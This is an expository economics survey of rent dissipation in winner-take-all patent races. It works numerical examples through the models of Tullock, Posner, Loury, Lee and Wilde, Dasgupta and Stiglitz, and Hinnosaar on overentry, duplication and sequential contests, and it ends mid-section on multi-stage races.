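# Rent dissipation in winner-take-all patent races and other ways to reward inventors

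## How competition for a fixed reward can use it up

In a patent race, several firms work towards the same invention and the law rewards only the first to succeed. Economists have studied such races since the late 1960s. Their main worry is that the firms' combined spending can approach the whole value of the reward, leaving the firms as a group with almost no net gain. They call this rent dissipation, and it is full when the combined spending equals the prize's expected value. The prize is whatever the winner receives, such as patent profits, cash or the lead in a market, and V is its value on the day of winning. A winner-take-all rule rewards only the first to succeed.

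Econlib's biography *Gordon Tullock* defines rent as what producers get minus the least they would have accepted to produce. An inventor who would have done the work for 30 and collects 100 has a rent of 70.

### Why pay inventors at all

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention in return for publishing its technical details, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Until the patent expires, its owner can sell the right, license it for a fee, or remain the only seller and charge as much as buyers will pay. After that, anyone may use the invention.

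The case for such a reward goes back to Kenneth Arrow, who explained in 1962 why markets handle new knowledge badly. Bryan and Williams retell his argument in *Innovation*, a 2021 survey of the field. Producing an idea is expensive, but copying it costs nothing. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of one more copy, which is zero, so nobody will pay for the original work. Ideas also inspire later ideas, and no patent is broad enough to let an inventor charge for that inspiration. Research is also risky, and inventors can't fully insure against failure, because an insurer can't see how hard they tried and a guaranteed income would tempt them to stop trying.

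The private value of an invention (what it earns its owner) tends to fall short of its social value (what it is worth to everyone). A patent narrows the gap, but while it lasts, some people who would have benefited from the invention cannot afford it. According to the economics textbook from CORE Econ, such rights can therefore be too strong, which keeps inventions from spreading, or too weak to reward the inventor.

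The private return to research can also exceed the social return. A new heart drug only slightly better than existing ones might capture nearly the whole market, earning its owner a fortune while patients gain very little. Racing can also cause too much research, because inventors ignore how their work lowers rivals' expected returns. Bryan and Williams accept both points but still judge that economies do too little research overall. One calculation they report, which attributes all economic growth to domestic research, gives a social return of up to 67%. After adjustments for other sources of growth, delays and similar factors, the return is still at least 20%. Another study, which measured how close firms are in technology and in their markets, found social returns at least twice the private ones. But these are averages over whole economies, so a particular race in which ten laboratories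 chase one molecule could still be very wasteful.

### One more entrant

Suppose a prize of 100 goes to one person drawn at random from all who apply, and applying takes a day's work worth 10. A lone applicant would come out 90 ahead. With five applicants, each has a chance worth 20. A sixth person would still gain by joining, since a one-in-six chance is worth about 16.7 and the day's work is worth only 10. But because the prize has not grown, the newcomer's 16.7 comes entirely out of the other five's expected winnings, and the group as a whole is poorer by a day's work. People keep joining until there are ten applicants, each doing work worth 10 for a chance worth 10. An eleventh would expect to lose, so entry stops there, with the applicants having used up work worth 100 on a prize of 100.

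Economists call this free entry. Anyone may join the race, so firms join until one more would expect a loss. The same thing happens on an open fishing ground, where each crew counts its own catch and ignores the fish it takes from everyone else. Haddock's 1986 article on property law, *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, treats any valuable, unclaimed asset that goes to whoever gets there first as a common pool of this kind. One of its examples is "free" student tickets for a popular football team, which students give up time to queue for before dawn.

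If the 10 is instead the price of a raffle ticket, the ten players still break even on average, but the organiser has their 100 and nobody has lost a day. The ticket money is a transfer, which changes who holds the money but not the total. Whether competition for a prize wastes anything therefore depends on whether the competitors use up resources, such as time, or only transfer money, and their total outlay alone doesn't show which. Haddock makes a related point about entry. A firm that enters a monopolised market hurts the incumbents, but its extra output lowers prices and buyers gain more than the incumbents lose. A newcomer to a common pool, by contrast, hurts the others by increasing the resources needed for the same catch.

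Research also differs from a raffle in that an extra contestant may improve the result. Suppose an invention is worth 100 to society and a patent passes all of that value to its owner. Each laboratory can spend 10 on a separate approach that has a 50% chance of working, and if several work, each successful laboratory is equally likely to have been first. One laboratory gives a 50% chance of getting the invention, two give 75% and three give 87.5%. The third adds 12.5 of expected value for its 10, so it is worthwhile. The fourth adds only 6.25, less than it spends. Under free entry it joins anyway, and so do five more, because with nine in the race each can still expect to receive about 11. Laboratories four to nine spend 60 between them and raise the expected value by 12.3. The difference, nearly 48, is duplication, which means spending by rivals on the same result beyond what the added speed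 or chance of success is worth.

The first three laboratories were all worth having, even though at most one of them could win the patent, so not every losing laboratory's budget was wasted. Each of the nine improved the odds a little, but that is not enough to justify having all nine.

### From tariffs and theft to patents

The general idea came from a puzzle about monopoly. In the 1950s, economists began to measure what monopolies cost the American economy. Arnold Harberger's well-known estimate was tiny, roughly 0.1% of national product. The method counted only the loss from purchases that high prices prevented. It excluded the extra money that remaining customers paid because, on the standard view, this was a transfer to the monopolist, not a loss to the economy.

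Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls how he came to doubt this. Imagine a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its competitors disappeared, and that can drive them out for $99. It will spend the $99. Its accounts will then show a profit of $1, so a statistician measuring monopoly profits will find almost none, even though the firm used $99 of resources to get the monopoly. Tullock was thinking mainly of firms that seek government protection, such as tariffs. He added theft because it shows the logic clearly. Stolen money only changes hands, but the burglar's time and the householder's locks use up resources. Three journals rejected his original paper, two because they thought it was wrong and one because it thought the ideas were already well known. The *Western Economic Journal*, then new and obscure, published it in 1967, and Tullock knew of no response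 at the time.

A year later Yoram Barzel worked out a version for innovation, in which competitors waste the prize by moving too early. Haddock illustrates it with land. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty western plot, their annual earnings would rise by 10 each year, reaching 200 in some future year t. The sensible plan is to leave the plot empty until then. But if the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, somebody will accept a loss of 10 to move in one year early and own the later surplus for good, somebody else will then move in two years early, and so on.

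How early the first farmer arrives depends on discounting, which means valuing later money below earlier money. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 110 next year is worth 100 now, and the first farmer arrives ten years too soon. Valued as of year t, the ten years of losses come to 1,100, which equals the future surplus and leaves nothing. Only one farmer moves west in this example and nobody duplicates work, so the loss comes entirely from arriving too early.

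The government can easily prevent a race for land by claiming the empty plots and selling them, since an owner with a secure title has no reason to hurry. Haddock concedes that this is much harder for inventions, because nobody can describe, let alone auction, many of the important patents of the next decade. He thinks a reward for being first may be the workable rule for inventions, provided the law limits how long the reward lasts.

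Anne Krueger arrived at Tullock's argument independently and gave it its name. Her 1974 paper, *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, described how businesses competed for scarce import licences. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need. Where licences went to wholesalers in proportion to their applications, too many small wholesalers went into business. Where officials used their own judgement, firms spent money on trips to the capital or hired the officials' relatives. Even bribes used up resources in her account, because the prospect of receiving them drew people into years of education and waiting for a government post.

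Krueger put the rents from such controls at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. These are estimates of the prizes, though they are often repeated as the cost of rent seeking. Krueger said it was difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe how fully people competed for the rents, but inferred from the size of the sums that they must have competed.

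*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) gives the clearest statement of full dissipation. In its example, ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million. If they are indifferent to risk, each spends $100,000, so together they spend as much as the monopoly is worth. The winner looks very profitable because it paid only a tenth of what it received, while the nine losers, whom nobody studies, bore most of the cost. Posner thought this was why economists had overlooked the cost for so long.

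Posner's result explicitly assumes that competition for the monopoly drives its expected profit to zero and that the cost of competing doesn't rise as more firms try. If the cost does rise, for example because rivals bid for the same scarce specialists, part of what they spend is rent to those specialists rather than a loss to society. Posner also made an exception for cases where an ordinary market would supply too little of something. The prospect of a monopoly can then draw in roughly the right amount of effort, and he regarded this as the economic justification for the patent system.

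### How complete the loss has to be

Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *Rent Seeking* that Tullock, Krueger and Posner all started by assuming full dissipation. That assumption need not hold. Tullock later remarked that he saw far less rent seeking than the size of the available rents would suggest.

To derive spending from a model rather than assume it, economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best available given what the others do. The standard example is a contest in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Let V be the prize, x one player's spending and X everyone's. The player expects to gain Vx/X − x, and it increases x until one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. With n identical players, x is X/n, so X = V(n − 1)/n. Hinnosaar (2018) uses this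 as the benchmark in *Optimal sequential contests*. Two rivals spend half the prize and ten spend 90% of it. Posner's ten firms would each spend $90,000 and keep an expected $10,000.

Total spending rises towards V as the number of rivals grows. It also rises when players can see what earlier ones have spent. In Hinnosaar's model, five players who move in turn spend more than 24 who move at the same time. Total spending never exceeds V in equilibrium, because anyone who expects a loss can stay out. Hillman and Long note that overspending requires emotion or error.

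Contests of this kind fit lobbying better than research, because the prize is available at once and stays the same size however much anyone spends. Models of patent races add time by giving each firm a discovery rate, its chance of succeeding per unit of time if nobody has succeeded yet. A laboratory with a constant rate of 10% a year takes ten years on average to succeed. Two such laboratories working independently have a joint rate of 20%, which cuts the average wait to five years. Economists can use discounting to value the five years saved and compare that value with the second laboratory's costs. Glenn Loury used this kind of model in 1979 to show that free entry can bring in too many firms.

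Economists now apply the same models to companies racing to develop advanced AI. As in the older cases, they need to work out how much of the prize the race uses up and whether another way of paying for the result would use up less.

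## Loury's model of too many firms spending too much

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, asked how much competition among firms doing research is best. Adam Smith's followers had favoured many competitors, while Joseph Schumpeter had argued that firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. Loury assumed that the first firm to invent receives a lasting reward, then worked out how much each firm spends to win it and how many firms enter the race.

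### What each firm maximises

In the model, n identical firms pursue the same invention. Each makes a single nonrefundable payment, x, at the start. The payment buys a discovery rate, h(x), which stays constant until some firm succeeds. A firm's chance of succeeding by time t is 1 − e^(−ht), so a firm with a rate of 0.1 a year has a 39% chance of succeeding within five years and a 63% chance within ten. Independent firms' rates add up, so if a firm's rivals have a combined rate of a, the first success arrives at the rate a + h.

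The firm's chance of being first is its share of the total rate, h/(a + h). It also has to wait for the prize. With a discount rate of r, waiting shrinks the prize on average to (a + h)/(a + h + r) of its value on the day of winning. Multiplying the two fractions by V gives the expected prize, and the firm chooses x to maximise that prize minus its payment:

V h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

Suppose two firms each have a rate of 0.1, the prize is 100 and the discount rate is 5% a year. The wait reduces the prize to 80 in today's money. Each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected prize is 40.

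Loury treats the prize as an endless flow of V a year. At a discount rate of r, that flow is worth V/r on the day of winning, so his formulas have V/r where those here have V.

If the firms are very patient, r is close to zero and the expression becomes V h/(a + h) − x. As Hinnosaar points out, the race is then equivalent to a contest for a fixed prize. If the discovery rate is also proportional to spending, the race is the standard contest, in which ten rivals together spend 90% of the prize's value.

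A firm keeps raising its payment until the last unit spent adds just one unit to its expected prize. Writing h′(x) for the extra discovery rate which that last unit buys, the condition is:

V h′(x) (a + r) / (a + h(x) + r)² = 1

Because the firms are identical, Loury looks for a Nash equilibrium in which they all pay the same amount, x*. Each firm then faces n − 1 rivals with a combined rate of a = (n − 1)h(x*), and the condition becomes:

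V h′(x*) [(n − 1)h(x*) + r] / [n h(x*) + r]² = 1

From this, Loury works out how x* changes as the number of firms changes. He doesn't solve for x* itself because that would require a specific formula for h.

### More rivals and smaller budgets

Suppose, for example, that h(x) = 0.03√x, so a firm must quadruple its budget to double its discovery rate, and that V is still 100 and r is still 0.05. The "best" columns show what the firms would choose if they set a common budget to maximise their combined net gain.

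| Firms | Each firm pays | Best payment per firm | Average wait in equilibrium | Combined net gain in equilibrium | Best combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 years | 56.6 | 62.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 years | 52.4 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 years | 50.5 | 76.4 |

As rivals join, each firm spends less, but total spending rises from 24 to 42 and the invention arrives sooner. Loury found the same pattern for any race with at least two identical firms, provided that the others cut back only slightly when one firm spends a little more. Each firm spends less because it pays its whole budget on the first day, and each new rival makes it more likely that the race will end before its spending produces anything. A firm whose own discovery rate exceeded its rivals' combined rate plus the discount rate would instead spend more in response to stronger rivals, but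 no firm has such a lead when all are identical.

The table also shows every firm spending more than is best for the group. When a firm raises its discovery rate, it brings the invention forward, which benefits the group. It also wins some races that a rival would otherwise have won, which gains the group nothing. The term (a + r) in the firm's condition combines the two effects. A planner maximizing the firms' combined gain would replace it with r, because the part with a is exactly what the rivals lose.

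With five firms in the example, the rivals' combined rate is about 0.32. The last unit each firm spends raises its own expected prize by 1, but about 0.87 of that comes from its rivals' expected winnings and only 0.13 from having the invention sooner. *Distributional Competition* (2026) describes the same gap between private and social gains in a more general race, where firms choose how risky their research is. A firm values winning the full patent prize, while a planner values only how much sooner the firm makes the discovery than its rivals would have.

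### Entry until the profit is gone

So far the number of firms has been fixed. Under free entry, it depends on how productive a small research budget is. If returns diminish from the first unit of spending, as they do with the square-root formula, a firm can always expect some profit from a small enough budget, so entry never stops. Each firm's profit shrinks towards zero, but the firms' combined profit may not. In the square-root example, total spending approaches 50, half the prize, as the number of firms grows.

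Loury also considered research in which returns to spending increase at first and diminish only once the laboratory is larger. A laboratory may need a building, instruments and a trained team before it has any real chance of success, so doubling a very small budget more than doubles the discovery rate. Tiny budgets are then useless, so only a finite number of firms can break even. Firms keep joining the race until expected profit is zero.

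Too many firms have therefore joined the race. When every firm expects zero profit, their combined expected gain is also zero. Expected profit per firm falls as the number of firms rises, so a smaller group would expect a positive profit.

Firms in this equilibrium are also too small. A laboratory's discovery rate per dollar, h(x)/x, is highest at a particular budget. Loury showed that firms earning zero profit spend less than that, and he called this excess capacity. Fewer, larger laboratories could therefore produce the same total discovery rate for less money.

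A simpler example isolates the effect of the number of firms. Suppose each firm spends 10 on research, which gives it a discovery rate of 0.1 a year. Spending less gives it no chance of discovery, and spending more doesn't raise the rate. The prize is again 100 and the discount rate 5%. With n firms, the expected present value of the prize is 100 × 0.1n/(0.1n + 0.05), and each firm can expect an equal share of it.

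| Firms | Average wait | Expected prize today | Total spending | Combined net gain | Net gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 66.7 | 10 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | 80.0 | 20 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 85.7 | 30 | 55.7 | 18.6 |
| 9 | 1.1 years | 94.7 | 90 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 year | 95.2 | 100 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

Nine firms enter, because the ninth still expects to gain 0.5 and a tenth would expect to lose 0.5. Together they spend 90, which is 95% of the expected prize, and keep a net gain of 4.7. A planner would choose two firms, for a net gain of 60.

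Each of these firms would eventually succeed on its own, so adding firms only makes the invention arrive sooner. Going from two firms to nine brings it forward by almost four years on average, which is worth 14.7 in present value but costs 70. The ninth firm adds about 0.6 to the value of the invention but expects to collect 10.5, nearly all of it at the expense of the other eight.

Even if the discount rate is 20% instead of 5%, eight firms still enter and together they gain nothing, although three firms are now as good as two.

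Golden (2025), in *Patents’ “Self-Consistency” Question*, applies a similar entry rule to a race in which every entrant may fail. In one example, a second entrant has a 15% chance of winning but raises the overall chance of success only from 25% to 30%.

In his welfare results, Loury assumes that the invention is worth as much to society as to the winner. The case for fewer firms weakens when society gains much more than the winner can collect. He also assumes that every firm is pursuing the same invention. Belleflamme (2013), in *Patent races*, notes that overinvestment is less likely in industries where firms can take different approaches without infringing one another's patents.

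### Paying until somebody wins

Most laboratories pay salaries and other running costs for as long as a project lasts, rather than paying for all their research at the start, and they can stop when a rival wins. Lee and Wilde (1980) rebuilt Loury's model with running costs in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a response that reused his title. In their version, x is a firm's spending per year, which continues until some firm succeeds. Each firm also pays a fixed sum, F, to enter.

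In discounted terms, the race lasts 1/(a + h + r) years on average. The firm's expected running costs are therefore x/(a + h + r), and its expected profit is:

(V h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F

With this change, more rivals make each firm spend more per year, which is the opposite of Loury's result.

To see why, let W be the value of a firm's place in the race once it has paid F, which is the fraction in the formula above. Lee and Wilde's condition for the best level of spending then simplifies to:

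h′(x) (V − W) = 1

A firm that wins now receives the prize V but gives up its place in the race, which is worth W because the firm might have won later anyway. Its gain from winning now is therefore V − W. Additional rivals lower W, which raises this gain and leads each firm to spend more.

The same incentive exists in Loury's model. Writing G for the firm's expected prize, V h/(a + h + r), his condition becomes:

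h′(x) (V − G) / (a + h(x) + r) = 1

Additional rivals reduce G, which by itself would make the firm spend more. But they also end the race sooner, so a higher discovery rate is useful for less time, and a firm that has already paid gets no refund for the lost time. Among identical firms this second effect is larger, so each firm spends less. In Lee and Wilde's model, a shorter race reduces the cost and benefit of extra effort in the same proportion, so only the incentive to spend more remains.

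The square-root formula shows how much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. If x now means spending per year and the entry cost is zero, each firm's yearly spending rises from 1.53 with two firms to 1.87 with five and 2.04 with ten. But the race also ends sooner, so the present value of each firm's expected payments falls from 12.3 to 7.3 and then to 4.3. Those totals are almost the same as the one-off payments of 12.0, 7.3 and 4.2 in Loury's version.

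Loury's finding about excess capacity also depends on how firms pay. In Lee and Wilde's version, firms that at least break even operate beyond the point where h(x)/x is highest, whereas Loury's zero-profit firms operate below it.

Under either cost assumption, a given number of firms each spend more than is best for the group, and free entry brings in too many firms. A win ends the race for everyone, so a planner would subtract the value of all n places from the prize and set h′(x)(V − nW) equal to 1. Each firm subtracts only the value of its own place, so it overestimates the group's gain from a win. With five firms in the square-root example, each spends 1.87 a year, but 0.52 would be best for the group.

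Both models also fix each firm's effort for the whole race. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary it over time, up to a date when they would abandon the project. Firms again pay only while nobody has succeeded. If a patent gives the winner everything, each firm works harder as that date approaches and, as in Lee and Wilde's model, when it has more rivals. If imitators can also profit, more rivals may instead reduce each firm's effort. Raising the imitators' reward makes firms work less hard, but even when imitating pays as well as inventing, they don't simply wait for somebody else to succeed, because they can't be sure that any rival will succeed in time.

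The model also makes the simplifying assumption that past work doesn't help. With a constant discovery rate, a laboratory that has been searching for nine years is no closer to success than one that opened today. No firm can fall behind, so none has a reason to give up while the race continues. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* examines races in which firms can get ahead. If a firm that is behind has no way to overtake, even a very small lead can make it drop out and stop spending long before anyone has the invention. When research has several stages, a firm that is behind can still jump ahead at a later one, which gives it a reason to keep competing.

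## Dasgupta and Stiglitz on research that is too fast and too alike

In 1980, a year after Loury's paper, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published two papers on competition in research. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* is about races for a single patent. Some of these races depend partly on luck, as Loury's do, while in others the firm that spends most is certain to win. In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, each firm does research to lower its own production costs, so there is no race with a single winner, as Vickers (1985) explains in *Patent Races and Market Structure*.

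### When the highest spender always wins

Suppose a firm can choose when it finishes by choosing its budget. Inventing in T years costs 200/T, so halving the time doubles the cost. The prize is worth 100 on the day of winning, so at a discount rate of 5% a year it is worth 100e^(−0.05T) today.

| Years to invention | Prize in today's money | Research cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 20 | 41 |
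| 7.7 | 68 | 26 | 42 |
| 5 | 78 | 40 | 38 |
| 3 | 86 | 67 | 19 |
| 2.2 | 89 | 89 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | −10 |

A firm without rivals would finish in about 7.7 years and gain about 42. But if others can do the same research, one of them could spend slightly more than 26, finish slightly sooner and take the prize. The same is true of any plan that leaves a profit, so a firm that must commit its money before the others choose can keep them out only by planning to finish in about 2.2 years. Nobody can beat that date without making a loss.

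Only one firm does any research, so there is no duplication, yet the race uses up the whole prize. Finishing five and a half years sooner adds 21 to the prize's present value but costs an extra 63. Haddock's western farmer lost the surplus in the same way, by arriving too early. Someone who counted only one laboratory might conclude that there was no race.

Buyers may still gain from the haste. If the invention is worth more to society than to its owner, the earlier date can be better than the one a lone firm would choose. In this example, the earlier date is better once the social value exceeds about 300, three times the prize. It would be the best possible date, at 2.2 years, only if the social value were about 900.

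The assumption that one firm commits first matters a great deal, because no set of fixed budgets is stable if all the firms choose at the same moment. If one firm spends 50, a rival can win by spending 51, and if everyone else spends nothing, the remaining firm wants to spend as close to nothing as it can. Vickers describes an equilibrium in which firms choose their budgets at random. With two firms and a prize worth V whenever it arrives, each firm's budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and V. Together they spend V on average, so dissipation is again full, but on average a third of the money now goes on the loser's research. In a particular race they may together spend well over V, even though neither expected to lose money.

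### A monopolist that patents first

The same reasoning suggests why a monopolist might patent a rival technology before anyone else can. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 to its present owner. A challenger can enter the market only by winning a new patent, and competition would then leave each firm with 35. The challenger will spend up to 35 on the patent. The monopolist will spend up to 65, because winning means keeping 100 instead of 35. The monopolist can therefore spend 35 to patent the technology, which it may never use, just before the challenger could profitably do so, and keep 65 after research costs.

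The monopolist is willing to pay more because two competing firms usually earn less in total than one monopolist. Dasgupta and Stiglitz thought it natural to let the monopolist move first, since it is already in the industry. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached a similar result in 1982 with an auction in which only the winner pays. Vickers objects that losing firms can't recover what they have spent on research.

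If the challenger has to commit first instead, it spends nothing, because it knows that the monopolist would outspend any sensible budget. The monopolist then wins the patent at almost no cost. Vickers concludes that no order of moves is entirely satisfactory in a model where firms choose their budgets once, at the start. A tiny lead can be enough to keep rivals out, as in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, so the threat of entry uses up the value of the prize only if the leader must commit its money before seeing what its rivals do.

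Uncertainty about the date of discovery can also weaken the monopolist's incentive. The monopolist keeps earning its old profits until the discovery is made, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger with no existing profits to lose. Reinganum argued in 1983 that this uncertainty could reverse Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the different results came from the order of moves.

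Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that their result also assumes that nobody can sell a patent. If sales are possible, a challenger that is better at research wins the race. In the example, it could then sell the patent to the monopolist for a price between 35 and 65. The monopoly would survive, but the more efficient firm would have done the research.

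When there are several established firms, each would prefer that another pay to keep newcomers out. Vickers found that this can let a challenger in, although the established firms may be able to prevent it by forming a joint venture.

### When luck decides the race

For races that depend on luck, Dasgupta and Stiglitz used almost the same model as Loury, except that each firm ignores its own effect on how soon the race will end. With free entry, each laboratory then operates at the size that gives the highest discovery rate per dollar, whereas Loury's laboratories are too small. The number of laboratories can still be wrong.

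Let H be the firms' combined discovery rate and S the invention's value to society. An extra unit of discovery rate earns its owner V/(r + H), and under free entry firms join until this equals its cost. For society, the same extra unit is worth Sr/(r + H)², because it only brings the invention forward. Comparing the two shows that free entry produces too much research whenever:

S/V < 1 + H/r

Suppose the discount rate is 5%. If the average wait for the invention under competition is one year, H is 1 and there is too much research unless the invention is worth at least 21 times as much to society as to the winner. If the average wait is 20 years, H is 0.05 and the threshold falls to two. Races for inventions that are nearly within reach are therefore the most likely to be wasteful. Competition may well produce too little slow, difficult research, which is why Vickers reports that the overall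 comparison with the social optimum is ambiguous.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz also concluded that firms may take too little risk. This can happen if the winning firm collects a smaller share of the social value of a very large breakthrough than of a modest one, because firms then undervalue long shots. But de Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, showed that in winner-take-all races with symmetrically distributed invention times, firms never take less risk than is best for society and may take more.

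*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows how a race can reward too much risk. Suppose a rival's result is equally likely to have any quality from 4 to 5. A firm can choose a project with the same distribution or a riskier one spread evenly from 3 to 6. The better result wins, and its quality is its value to both the winner and society. Switching to the riskier project raises the firm's expected reward by 0.28 but society's expected benefit by only 0.22. The other 0.06 comes from the rival, which loses some races it would have won with a good result. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the firm will still choose it, although this leaves society worse off.

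The bias depends on the rival having a reasonable chance of a very good result. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, used a different contest model and again found that firms take too little risk. Economists' models thus don't settle even the direction of the bias, so a reward designed to correct it could make it worse.

### Many firms making the same improvement

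In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, firms compete in an ordinary product market and do research to reduce their own costs. Suppose doubling a firm's research budget halves its unit cost, a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about 0.5%, and firms choose their output and research independently. With free entry, four firms enter and break even. Each spends 31% of what a planner would spend on a single laboratory whose method everyone could use, so their unit costs are about 3.2 times the planner's. Yet together they spend 26% more than the planner, because all four pay for the same improvement.

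These firms make too little technical progress, unlike the lone firm that finishes in 2.2 years. They also waste money by repeating one another's work, even without a prize for coming first.

### Choosing the same approach

Laboratories in a patent race also have to choose an approach. In the basic models, they succeed or fail independently of each other. But if they all use the same approach, they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case their luck is identical and the highest spender always wins, just as in the race without uncertainty. Vickers studied cases between independent and identical luck. He found that, under free entry, the more closely the laboratories' luck is linked, the fewer firms enter and the more research each one does.

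Parallel work is most useful when the approaches differ, but rivals may choose the same one. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100, which is also the invention's value to society. The standard approach has a 50% chance of working, and if it works for one laboratory it works for both. An alternative costs the same and has a 30% chance of working, independent of the standard approach. When both approaches succeed, each laboratory is equally likely to have been first.

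If both laboratories use the standard approach, each expects to receive 25 and society has a 50% chance of getting the invention. If one switches to the alternative, society's chance rises to 65%, but the laboratory that switches expects only 22.5, while its rival expects 42.5. So neither switches, although a switch would make the invention more likely at no extra cost.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove a more general version of this result. Two firms each choose a project from a range, and more similar projects have more similar outcomes. Unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, and the winner receives the full value of that result. A firm that chooses a project less like its rival's makes it more likely that one will succeed where the other fails. Part of that benefit goes to the rival, so the firms choose projects that are too similar. They also spend too much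 on improving their own chances, as in Loury's model.

These results assume a fixed number of firms and depend on how much unusual projects cost. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, contrast them with a 1986 model by Sudipto Bhattacharya and Dilip Mookherjee. In that model, identical firms that aren't too averse to risk choose very different projects, exactly as society would want.

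Dasgupta and Maskin's interest in similar projects came partly from the history of science, where several people often make the same discovery independently. They quote the biologist Peter Medawar's view that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would almost certainly have done so very soon. They also cite a history of the transistor which estimated that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. Competitors who would have reached the same result soon after the winner are not proof of waste, because even a sensible set of parallel projects will sometimes succeed twice.

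Firms also choose which problems to work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that competing firms put too many resources into the most rewarding problems and solve them too soon. As with free entry into a single race, researchers crowd into the best problems until together they earn no more than if they had all worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

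### Learning from a rival's failures

In the models so far, firms choose their approach once. Das and Klein let two firms change course as they learn. Each firm can use an established method, which succeeds at a known rate, or a new one, which may be faster or may never work. The firms don't know which, but if the new method works for one, it works for both. Each firm can see what the other is trying, so each month either firm works on the new method without success makes both more pessimistic about it. The model fixes the total amount of research, so it can show wasted effort but not overspending.

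If the firms are equally good at using the new method, both abandon it at the time that is best for the pair and gives the earliest expected breakthrough, however much of the reward goes to the winner. Competition distorts this timing when one firm is better at using the method. Each failure by the weaker firm makes the stronger firm give up sooner, so firms that pooled their profits would move the weaker firm to the established method early and leave more of the remaining trials to the stronger one. In a race, the weaker firm continues for longer, partly because its failures discourage the stronger firm, whose success would earn the weaker firm little or nothing.

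Under a winner-take-all rule, the weaker firm persists so long that it delays the expected breakthrough. If the two firms share the reward equally, the weaker firm gives up too soon, which also causes delay. The breakthrough is expected soonest when the winner receives a share of (r + λ)/(r + 2λ), where r is the discount rate and λ is the established method's discovery rate. With r at 5% and λ at 0.1 a year, the winner would receive 60% and the other firm 40%. The firms' combined profit, however, is highest under equal shares.

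Das and Klein suggest that duplicated effort could help explain why drug research became less productive between 1990 and 2010, while many countries were strengthening their patent laws. The timing fits, but they did not test whether stronger patents caused the decline. In the version published in 2024, they describe the firms' efforts as too clustered in the new method rather than duplicated, and again find that patents of intermediate strength bring the fastest breakthrough.

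## When a race wastes the prize and when it does not

In the standard contest, where each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, three equal rivals together spend 67 to win a prize worth 100. This result assumes that each rival sets its budget once, without seeing the others' budgets, and that the winner collects the invention's full value. Real races often break both assumptions, and depending on how they do, the rivals may spend nearly the whole prize or much less of it.

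### Budgets that rivals can see

Suppose three firms set their budgets one after another, and each knows what the earlier ones have spent. The last firm's best budget depends only on the total so far. It should spend 21 if the other two have spent 49, but only 16 if they have spent 64. The earlier firms can therefore reduce its budget by spending more, but it falls by less than theirs rises. Their extra 15 cuts its budget by 5, so total spending rises from 70 to 80.

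Hinnosaar shows that the same is true of longer sequences. Every firm except the last has an extra incentive to spend because it can discourage the firms that choose after it, and those firms cut back by less than the earlier ones add. With three firms, the budgets are about 36, 26 and 17, or 79 in total. The first firm does best, with an expected gain of 9.6, but it would gain 11.1 if all three chose in secret.

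| Firms | Total spending when budgets are secret | Total spending when firms move in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 79 |
| 4 | 75 | 91 |
| 5 | 80 | 96 |

Two firms each spend 25 whether they set their budgets at the same time or one after the other, because a small change in the first firm's budget around that level doesn't change the second firm's best reply.

When firms move in turn, each additional firm in a larger contest roughly halves the unspent part of the prize. Ten such firms leave less than 1 of the 100, while ten that choose in secret leave 10. Economists had found it hard to explain heavy dissipation without assuming an unrealistically large number of rivals, but in Hinnosaar's model five to ten are enough. In a long sequence, the first firm does about half the spending and the second about a quarter. A field with one big spender and several small ones may therefore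 use up more of the prize than a field of ten equals, even if it looks less competitive.

A government that wants less lobbying should therefore keep lobbying budgets secret, and one that wants more research should make research efforts public. But if a race already has too many laboratories, publicizing their efforts adds to the waste.

Each firm in this model sets its budget once. In practice, research usually takes years, and firms can react to their rivals' progress. That can reduce spending, because a firm that falls far enough behind may stop trying.

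### Rivals who give up

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two of three research stages, and each stage is a standard contest. If each firm has won one stage, the last stage is a standard contest for 100, in which each firm spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25.

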